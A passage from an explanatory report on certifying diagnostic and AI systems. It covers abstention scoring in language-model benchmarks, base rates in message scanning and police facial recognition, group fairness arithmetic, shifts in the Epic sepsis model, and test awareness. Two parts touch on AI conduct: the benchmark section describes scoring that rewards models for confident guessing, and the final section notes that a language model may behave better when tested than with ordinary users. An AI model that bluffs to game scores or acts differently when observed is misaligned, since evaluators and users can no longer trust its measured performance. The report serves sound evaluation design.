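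Trials of diagnostic software can already report refusals this way. The IDx-DR trial reported the share of patients whose photographs the system could grade, 96.1%, separately from its sensitivity and specificity. The 33 patients whose photographs it could not grade could have changed either figure. If all of them had the disease and the clinics sent them home, sensitivity would fall from about 87% to 173 ÷ 231, or 74.9%, just below the 75% the trial had to rule out. If none had it and the clinics sent them all to a specialist, specificity would fall from about 90% to 556 ÷ 654, or 85%.

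Neither extreme is likely, but the second is much less dangerous. A regulator can therefore require, as a condition of approval, that clinics refer every patient whose photographs can't be graded. The refusals then lead to some unnecessary appointments, but no patient goes untreated because of a blurred picture. The developer should also have to report how many patients needed a second set of photographs, since a busy clinic may not take a second set.

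### AI tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the harshest of the methods above and score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, argues that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model that is 5% sure of an answer will average 0.05 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the score, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

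The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Let c be the penalty and p the model's chance of being right. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × c

An honest refusal scores zero. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some level t, the certifier sets the expected score to zero at p = t:

t = (1 − t) × c, so c = t ÷ (1 − t)

Net benefit weights false alarms by the same ratio. When the required confidence is 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. At 75% it loses 3, and at 90% it loses 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% level, apparently by mistake.) Some school exams have also penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's engineering entrance exams.

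Two hypothetical models are given the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 70 right. The second gets 65 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 30.

| Required confidence | Penalty | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 20 |

An accuracy leaderboard ranks the first model higher, but the second is better for any use that requires more than about 17% confidence, which must include nearly every use a regulator would care about.

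Earlier researchers had also proposed penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state t in its instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers, and that the existing popular benchmarks should adopt the penalty. A separate test of honesty will have little influence if every other test rewards bluffing. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm varies with the use. But a certifier approves a system for a stated purpose, so it can choose t to suit that purpose. It can also run the same questions at several values of t. If a model told to answer only when it is 90% sure gets about 70% of its answers right, it is overconfident.

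Heavy penalties for wrong answers require careful marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that automatic graders can reject a valid answer because its wording is missing from the answer key. At a 90% threshold, each such mistake lowers the model's score by ten points, because the model loses nine points instead of gaining one.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on the questions it cannot answer correctly. This rate has the same flaw as a fingerprint error rate without the rest of the table. Its denominator, the number of questions the model did not get right, shrinks as the model learns more. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives six wrong answers. A model that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 10%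 of the rest also gives six. At a required confidence of 90%, the first scores 36 and the second −14, although the first has a hallucination rate six times as high.

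## Whether one standard can serve places and groups with different base rates

A change in the base rate invalidates a certificate that states accuracy or positive predictive value, but one that states sensitivity and false positive rate can stay valid if the cases get no harder. In mass screening, the base rate may be thousands of times lower in use than in the test, so a system that tested almost perfectly can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert.

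### Scanning a billion messages

Suppose software scans a billion messages, and one in a million contains illegal material. It detects 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Messages | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | about 1,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is correct. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 8,000 hours to find the 900 real cases. For half of the alerts to be right, the software could raise only 900 false ones, so its false positive rate would have to be:

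900 ÷ 999,999,000 ≈ 0.0000009

That is roughly one in a million, more than a thousand times lower than 0.1%. Even perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because it would add only 100 correct alerts.

An ordinary test can hide this problem. On 1,000 illegal and 1,000 harmless messages, the same software would raise about 900 correct alerts and one false one, a precision of 99.9%. Ofcom expects detection tools to work mainly on harmless data and says a test set would ideally reflect this. The National Crime Agency asked Ofcom to require explicit ratios of harmless to illegal content in test data. Ofcom was not convinced that the ratio should be fixed, and its advice to the government does not require one.

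A fixed ratio would make products easier to compare, but the resulting precision would still be wrong for any service with a different mix. A certifier can avoid this by measuring sensitivity on illegal content and the false positive rate on harmless content, then calculating precision for each service's mix. The harmless set has to be very large because, by the rule of three, showing a false positive rate below one in a million takes about three million harmless messages without a false alert. Harmless material is plentiful and legal to hold, so this half of the test is much easier to run than the half that needs illegal images.

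### Testing live facial recognition

British police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. The base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the list, so it depends on where the police put the cameras and whom they are looking for.

In 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. Volunteers mingled with the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total (Mansfield, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023). NPL then replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs. It later ran the same footage through a rival system, Corsight Apollo 4 (NPL, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo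 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). The table shows the expected false alert rates with a watchlist of 18,000.

| Cut-off | Detected, if on the list | False alerts, all volunteers | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 375 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | None observed | None observed |

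Raising the cut-off from 45 to 60 eliminates about 96% of false alerts and lowers detection by seven percentage points. With fewer false alerts overall, the absolute differences between groups also shrink. NEC's software behaved similarly. At its loosest setting, 22 of the 33 volunteers with false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. At its strictest setting, nobody had a false alert, but detection fell from 94% to 79%. Mansfield recommended using NEC's default cut-off of 0.6 or higher where possible.

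National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 in most situations. NPL sensibly applies this limit to the worst-served group as well as to the average. At a cut-off of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, Corsight's system meets the limit on average but not for Black women. With a watchlist of 1,800, it meets the limit in both cases, because there are a tenth as many photographs to match falsely. A certificate for this system would therefore need to state a maximum watchlist size as well as the cut-off.

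A system is more likely to pass NPL's fairness test in a small study than in a large one, though, because NPL calls a system inequitable only if the difference between groups is statistically significant and also matters in practice. At a cut-off of 55, NPL considers Corsight's system equitable based on seven false alerts involving three people. The published averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, who set off false alerts on about half of her walks. A rough upper confidence limit on the false-alert rate for Black women is one in 450, so the study has not shown that their rate is below one in 1,000.

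### The same technology on streets and in stations

Live facial recognition cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science advisory office. That is a positive predictive value of 99.5%. The cameras scanned more than three million faces, so there was one false alert for about every 300,000. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

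The police who patrol Britain's railways began a trial of facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). By September they had scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

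One false alert is too few for a precise estimate, but the false positive rate in the stations was evidently about as low as on the streets. The stations produced fewer correct alerts, however. The Met found about one person on its watchlist per 1,500 faces, and at that rate the rail police would have had more than 200 correct alerts by June. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* describes the targets as people wanted for serious offences, who may have been rarer. In Croydon, in south London, the Met scanned a similar number of people, just over 470,000, and made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

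The guideline of one in 1,000 looks very loose compared with these results. It would have allowed the Met about 3,000 false alerts instead of ten, and with that many, most alerts would have been wrong. A Home Office trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead, which aimed for the guideline's rate, had no false alerts among roughly 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That sample is large enough to show a rate below one in 2,500, but far too small to show a rate as low as the Met's.

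Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether they were significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about one time in 2,400. According to South West Londoner, the Met sends its cameras to crime hotspots, which it says often overlap with deprived areas. People who live there pass the cameras more often, so they would get more false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

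### Database searches and the new law

The police also search stored photographs for a match to an image of an unknown suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, the search should return nobody above the cut-off (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). When NPL tested the software used with the Police National Database, such searches wrongly returned somebody 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

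Those rates average about 0.7% across Britain's population. The software would therefore have passed a 1% limit on the average rate, despite being more than 130 times as likely to produce a false match for a Black person as for a white one. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

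The government announced legislation on November 4, 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to use independently tested technology, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A replacement for the biased search software has passed independent tests and should be available to forces in 2027. The announcement includes no maximum error rate, but a legal code of practice will follow and could set one.

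The law will also allow police to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This in effect sets a minimum base rate without specifying a number. The requirement is weak as worded, since wanted people could be at almost any busy station, including those in the rail trial.

### Why groups cannot be equal on every measure

Some differences between groups come from poor software, and developers can fix them, but others follow from arithmetic. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows which are unavoidable.

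Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and PPV its positive predictive value. As shares of the whole group, true positives are p × (1 − FNR) and false positives are (1 − p) × FPR. Among the "yes" answers, the ratio of false to true is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so:

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Rearranging gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

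If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because only the base-rate term in the formula changes between them. The exceptions are a system that never raises a false alarm and one that never detects anybody. If the "no" answers must also be equally reliable for both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only when prediction is perfect.

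Suppose system B, which has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, is applied to two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second.

| | First group | Second group, same error rates | Second group, same PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| False positives | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% | 2.2% |
| PPV | 82% | 67% | 82% |

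If the error rates are the same for both groups, a "yes" is less reliable for members of the second group. If a "yes" is instead made equally reliable for both, an innocent member of the first group is more than twice as likely as an innocent member of the second to get a false "yes".

This question arose in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had been labeled higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, since among defendants labeled higher risk, police later arrested 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants.

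Both sides had their numbers right. The rearrest rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and when rates differ, an imperfect score can't give both groups equally reliable labels as well as equal false positive and false negative rates. Courts still have to decide which measure to equalize. A judge deciding whether to believe a label cares about its reliability, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate. The rearrest rates also may not reflect actual reoffending, because arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

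Different base rates do not explain every gap between groups. For the police database searches to be equally reliable and equally sensitive for Black and white people, the odds that a suspect is in the database would have to be almost 140 times higher for Black suspects than for white suspects. That is implausible, so the software must be at fault.

### Equally accurate models, different answers

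Treating groups equally does not settle how a system treats each person. Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 job applicants correctly. If they never misclassify the same applicant, they disagree about 200 people, and whether each of those people is classified correctly depends on which model the employer bought.

Equally good models can disagree about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain that it arises from ordinary development choices, such as how to clean the data and what kind of model to train. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires developers to report performance for specific people as well as for whole datasets, and that when equally good models disagree about someone, their predictions for that person are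 unreliable.

Under this proposal, the developer trains several models of similar accuracy, measures how much they disagree on each case, and reports this to the organization using the system, which can send the disputed cases to a human. The method requires only retraining, so it works with almost any kind of model, and an auditor might be able to use it too.

The legal argument is less certain, because the Act's phrase "specific persons or groups of persons" could refer to kinds of people rather than to individuals. Agreement among models is also limited evidence that an answer is right, since ten models trained on the same biased records can all make the same mistake. A certifier should therefore treat agreement as only a modest reason to trust an answer, though disagreement is still a good reason to distrust one.

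### What a certificate could require

A certifier can state the range of base rates for which it approves a system. If at least half of the alerts must be correct, the odds that a case is positive must be at least the false positive rate divided by the sensitivity. System B therefore needs a base rate of at least about 5.3%. A face recognition system that detects 89% of the people on its watchlist and raises one false alert per 300,000 faces needs at least one listed person in about 270,000. But users often don't know their base rate. Even scanning 330,000 faces in the rail trial could not establish it, because a trial that finds nobody is still compatible with a rate of one detectable person in 110,000.

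A cap on false alerts per day avoids this difficulty. Mansfield estimated that a false alert rate of one in 25,000 would mean one or two false alerts a day with crowds like those in the NEC test. A force that scans bigger crowds would need a higher cut-off or a shorter watchlist to stay under the cap. Officers usually find out quickly whether an alert was wrong, so the cap is easy to enforce. But the rail trial would have met almost any cap while finding nobody, so a certifier should also require a minimum share of correct alerts.

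Local checks can catch problems that a national test misses. Mansfield suggests running photographs of the test volunteers against a real watchlist before a deployment, to see which groups would get the most false alerts. This requires few resources, and it is useful because the mix of people on the list affects who gets falsely matched. A pilot can also measure how many wanted people pass a given place, but the police should decide beforehand what result would make them stop, because otherwise they can continue whatever the pilot finds.

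For groups, the best rule is probably a maximum false positive rate that every group must meet, as in NPL's use of the one-in-1,000 guideline. Unlike a demand for equality on every measure, this rule is mathematically possible to meet, and a developer cannot satisfy it by making the system worse for everyone else. However, it requires larger tests. Showing that Black women's false positive rate is below one in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 is equivalent to showing that it is below 1% with NPL's list of 180,000. If repeated walks by the same woman add little information, the rule of three requires about 300 Black women with no false alerts, and NPL's footage includes 60.

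## Whether test performance carries over to new cases

Sensitivity and specificity often change with the mix of people tested. A system finds some sick patients more easily than others, so its sensitivity is an average over the kinds of sick patient in the test, much as accuracy is an average over sick and healthy people. Specificity is a similar average over healthy people. Many people take both to be fixed properties of a test because each uses only one column of the two-by-two table. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for doctors, recommends treating them as "inherently stable" and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts.

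Suppose a system detects 95% of easy cases but only 60% of hard ones. If 10% of the positive cases in the test are hard, its sensitivity is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

If half of the positive cases at a hospital are hard, it is:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The same system passes an 85% threshold in the test but would fail it at the hospital. It meets the threshold only where fewer than about 29% of positive cases are hard.

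Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study with too narrow a range of sick and healthy patients can make a test look better than it is. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which doctors had greeted with optimism but later found disappointing.

Hard cases often lie near the line between sick and healthy. A person has diabetes if her fasting glucose is above a set level, and because measurements are imperfect, a test is most likely to misclassify people near that level. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test that researchers evaluate at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who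 is, so the test looks more accurate than it would in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

The base rate often changes with the case mix. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses and found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with the base rate in eight of them. They think the likely cause is something that affects all three measures, such as how ill the patients are.

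Correcting for the base rate therefore fixes only part of the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. Among his patients with coughs and colds, 10% have such an infection. One study of the test compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. At a base rate of 10%, the first study's figures would make 78% of positive results correct, and the second's would make 50% correct.

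Likelihood ratios change too. In this example, the ratio for a positive result is 32 in the first study and 9 in the second. In a real study of an exercise test for heart disease, it was 17 for patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 for those with higher blood pressure. A system that reports the strength of evidence instead of a "yes" can therefore be well calibrated at one hospital and badly calibrated at another.

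### Bullets, guns and examiners

In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024), a study by NIST and the research organization Noblis, 49 practicing firearms examiners made 3,156 comparisons. The bullets ranged from intact to fragmented, came from various models of gun, and were either hollow-point or full metal jacket. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), by the Bullet Black Box Working Group of 17 specialists, most of them firearms examiners, considers what the results mean for casework.

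Examiners gave more inconclusive answers as the damage to the bullets increased. They also gave far more for bullets from Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels had rounded grooves, than for bullets from conventional barrels. Results also varied among guns with conventional barrels. The working group expects that a study using only Ruger P95D pistols would have found many more correct answers than one using only SIG Sauer P229s with the same ammunition.

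Almost all the wrong exclusions occurred when an examiner compared a hollow-point bullet with a full metal jacket bullet from the same gun and had no test-fired bullets to help. When bullets came from different guns, examiners almost always excluded a match if the calibers differed, but often called the comparison inconclusive if the guns were of the same make and model. Every false identification involved bullets of the same caliber with the same number and width of grooves. A researcher could therefore lower a study's false positive rate just by adding pairs of bullets of different calibers.

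Two of the 49 examiners made more than half of the false identifications, and three made nearly half of the wrong exclusions. All 49 were volunteers, so nobody knows how common such error-prone examiners are in the profession. With bullets in good condition, examiners did about as well comparing two crime-scene bullets as comparing one crime-scene bullet with three test-fired ones.

Hicklin and colleagues advise against summarizing the study with overall rates. The working group explains that such a rate is "an average across an arbitrary mix" of guns, ammunition and damage, which may differ greatly from the mix at any particular laboratory. Anyone who quotes a rate from the study should state which guns, ammunition and bullet quality it covers, how it counts inconclusives, and that rates vary between examiners.

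Most of the group's 14 recommendations are about casework. A second examiner should check every decision, including inconclusives, preferably without knowing the first examiner's answer. Examiners should not choose who checks their work, and laboratories should consider recording how often the two examiners agree. Laboratories should write specific rules for exclusions that involve different types of ammunition, and include difficult guns and damaged bullets in training and proficiency tests. In court, examiners should not imply that they always reach the same answer.

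The study supports the call for independent checks. No second examiner repeated a false identification, and most wrong exclusions were not repeated either, although an average of only 2.3 examiners saw each set of bullets. In a questionnaire, 12% of participants said their agencies always required blind checks, and 61% said their agencies checked only some decisions.

The group's advice on quoting rates is harder for a court to follow because the study was too small to measure the error rate precisely for any one combination of gun and ammunition. A judge who rightly ignores the overall rate therefore has no precise figure to use instead.

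### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off.

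Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in 2021. They found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations. The model missed 67% of these cases even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, the federal institute that supported the research.

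The model did worse in Michigan than in Epic's own test, but the change of setting may not explain all of the difference, because the two tests also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, the US public health agency, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis.

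In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They scored the model on 77,582 hospitalizations in three ways, using the same cut-off each time.

| Predictions that count | Sensitivity | Correct alerts | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient leaves | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
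| Only those before the patient meets the sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

An area of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied that other organizations had studied the model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. Such benefits would be a good reason for those hospitals to keep the model, but a hospital that wants early warnings should look at the bottom row.

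A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the revised model outperformed the original at all four. To compare the sites, they found the cut-off at each one that gave 60% sensitivity.

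| Health system | Base rate | Cut-off | False positive rate | Correct alerts | Septic patients left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 20% |

A smaller share of alerts is correct at Michigan than at MetroHealth because Michigan's false positive rate is four times as high. If the error rates were the same, Michigan's share would be larger, since its base rate is more than twice MetroHealth's. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital, while large referral centers like Michigan's see more sepsis that develops during a long stay. The cut-offs differ partly because each site had tuned its own version of the model, so a national pass mark tied to one cut-off would make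 no sense.

The last column shows septic patients the study excluded because they met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. If we count these patients as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42%.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They evaluated it on the same hospitals and patients under three standard definitions of sepsis, and the area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

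The middle figure, for the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, also depends heavily on the mix of patients. For patients admitted through the emergency department, who had most of the sepsis, the area was only 0.75. The overall figure is higher largely because two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most of those patients were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

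Even a standard definition of sepsis may not suit a model meant to prompt treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the most common research definition of sepsis. At Emory, the typical correct alert in Wong's study came 1.9 hours before that point. By the clinicians' standard, many of those alerts would have been too late.

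### Which shifts arithmetic can correct

Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the cases in a test and the cases the system handles in use. The remedy depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | What a certifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | A clinic's test moves to mass screening | The new base rate |
| Case mix | More of the bullets are damaged | The share of each kind of case in use, and test results for each kind |
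| Meaning of the label | A hospital stops defining sepsis by billing codes | New correct answers |
| Equipment | A clinic buys a different camera | New images or measurements |

If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the certifier can recalculate the predictive values. If the case mix changes, the certifier can reweight the results, as in the example with easy and hard cases:

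sensitivity in use = sum over kinds of case of (share of positive cases in use × sensitivity for that kind)

Specificity can be reweighted the same way, using the share of each kind of case among the negatives. Reweighting requires the developer to have recorded which cases were hard, and the system to do as well on each kind in use as it did in the test. The test must also include enough hard cases, and reweighting cannot help if it has none. If the test had 200 positive cases, 20 of them hard, the margin of error on the original 91.5% is about four percentage points. Reweighting to half hard cases gives 77.5% with a margin of about 11 points, because half of the estimate now depends on 20 patients.

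Reweighting also fails when the label or the equipment changes, because the old results were scored against a different label or came from different inputs. The new data can sometimes come from the same patients. Dutta and colleagues could apply three definitions to the same patients because the hospital's records contained the necessary measurements. For a new camera, a developer can photograph the same patients with both cameras and check how often the system's answer changes, although some of the patients must have the disease for the comparison to measure any change in sensitivity.

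In practice, several things often change at once. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, had a sensitivity ten percentage points lower in clinics than an almost identical version had in the laboratory. Differences in the photographs, the case mix and the standard for a correct answer could all have contributed to the drop, and comparing the two sensitivity figures cannot show how much each contributed.

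### Too many groups to test

One remedy is to report results separately for each kind of case, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten gun models, two types of ammunition, four grades of damage, and matching and non-matching pairs would make 160 groups. If researchers divided the bullet study's 3,156 comparisons evenly, each group would have about 20. Finding no errors in 20 comparisons would show only that the error rate for that group is probably below 14%.

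Estimates for groups with few cases can also look more precise than they are. In the Massachusetts study, only one of 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics had sepsis. The area under the curve for this group was 0.80 under one definition and 0.04 under another, and each figure had a confidence interval no more than three points wide. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling their own data, so the intervals don't account for how differently a second septic patient might have scored.

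Setting a separate pass mark for each group also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing in each of 20 groups, and the results are independent, it will fail in at least one group 64% of the time.

A certifier can deal with much of this by choosing a few groups in advance, based on what is known to cause errors, and requiring more hard cases. If the 200 positive cases in the earlier example were half easy and half hard, the margin of error on the 77.5% would fall from 11 points to about five without adding patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues also point to statistical models that estimate the effect of each characteristic from the whole dataset. These models need fewer cases than separate groups do, but they usually assume that the effects combine in a simple way, and the effects of gun and ammunition may not combine that way.

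For groups that remain too small, the certifier can limit the certificate to the kinds of case the developer has tested. A bullet-comparison program might get approval only for intact bullets of the same ammunition type from conventional barrels. Software can enforce some of these limits, for instance by rejecting photographs from an unknown camera. But the excluded cases may be the ones where people most need help. Epic's advice about the first hour is a limit of this kind, and it left out 30% of Michigan's septic patients.

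Testing at several outside sites can reveal shifts that nobody thought to list, but the number of sites then matters more than the number of patients. In Wong's study, the confidence interval for specificity at each of the four health systems was at most one percentage point wide, yet the estimates ranged from 83% to 96%. That is enough to show that performance varies between sites. But if the four were a random sample of health systems, a standard calculation would put specificity at a fifth anywhere from about 45% to 99%, so four sites are too few to reliably predict performance at another hospital.

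That hospital should therefore test the system on its own patients first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Mass General Brigham did this by running the model for almost six months without showing the scores to clinicians. A large hospital can do this fairly cheaply, since it already has the records. A small one may see too few sepsis cases for such a test and would have to rely on results from similar hospitals. This is a good reason for certifiers to require developers to publish results by site.

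An expiry date guards against changes over time, but it can come too late. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* describes a sudden change, and a certificate with two years left would have stayed valid through it. Mass General Brigham, however, detected no drift during its trial, so very short certificates would often waste money. A sensible certificate would expire after a few years, or earlier if the equipment, the definition of the disease or the mix of patients changes substantially.

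In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original model, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. Even a long expiry date would have required those organizations to retest the model or replace it.

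## What happens when the tested know the test

Even realistic test cases can give a misleading score if the people or systems know they are being tested. An examiner may become more cautious than usual, a developer may train its product on the questions, and a language model may behave better than it does with ordinary users. A published pass mark adds to the temptation to optimize for the test, because everyone knows which number to improve.

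Hospitals have measured this effect on their own staff. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, trained observers recorded whether health workers cleaned their hands when they should, some watching openly and others covertly. Compliance differed by 24 percentage points between open and covert observation, and earlier studies had found differences of 7 to 34 points. The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory where researchers studied working conditions in the 1920s and 1930s. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* notes that the term is vague and that the original studies have attracted harsh criticism, but the hand-washing results don't depend on those studies.

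### Mock cases in Houston

Accredited forensic laboratories must test their examiners, but the examiners usually know which items are tests. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began adding mock cases to ordinary work, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect using a fake-name website and pick a Houston address from an online map. They obtain a genuine police case number and send the evidence through the police property room. They put a real officer's name on the request for analysis and warn the officer that an examiner may call with questions.

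Experienced examiners can spot a mock case from small details. Some early mock cases had suspiciously neat handwriting on the forms, so the quality staff started writing with their other hand. One firearms examiner recognized a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". A third guessed correctly because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 mock cases that were meant to be secret and had spotted 51 of them (6%), including 11% of the drug cases and three of the 25 firearms cases.

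An analyst who spots a mock case gets a gift card, and one who wrongly suspects a real case pays $1. The reward makes analysts more suspicious, but without it the laboratory would rarely learn when they had recognized a mock case. The 6% detection rate is still a minimum, since some analysts may have suspected a mock case without reporting it.

Houston's firearms examiners made no false identifications or eliminations in these tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 cases, which 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The laboratory deliberately made many of the comparisons hard, for example by using Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly. Two examiners also had to agree on each result.

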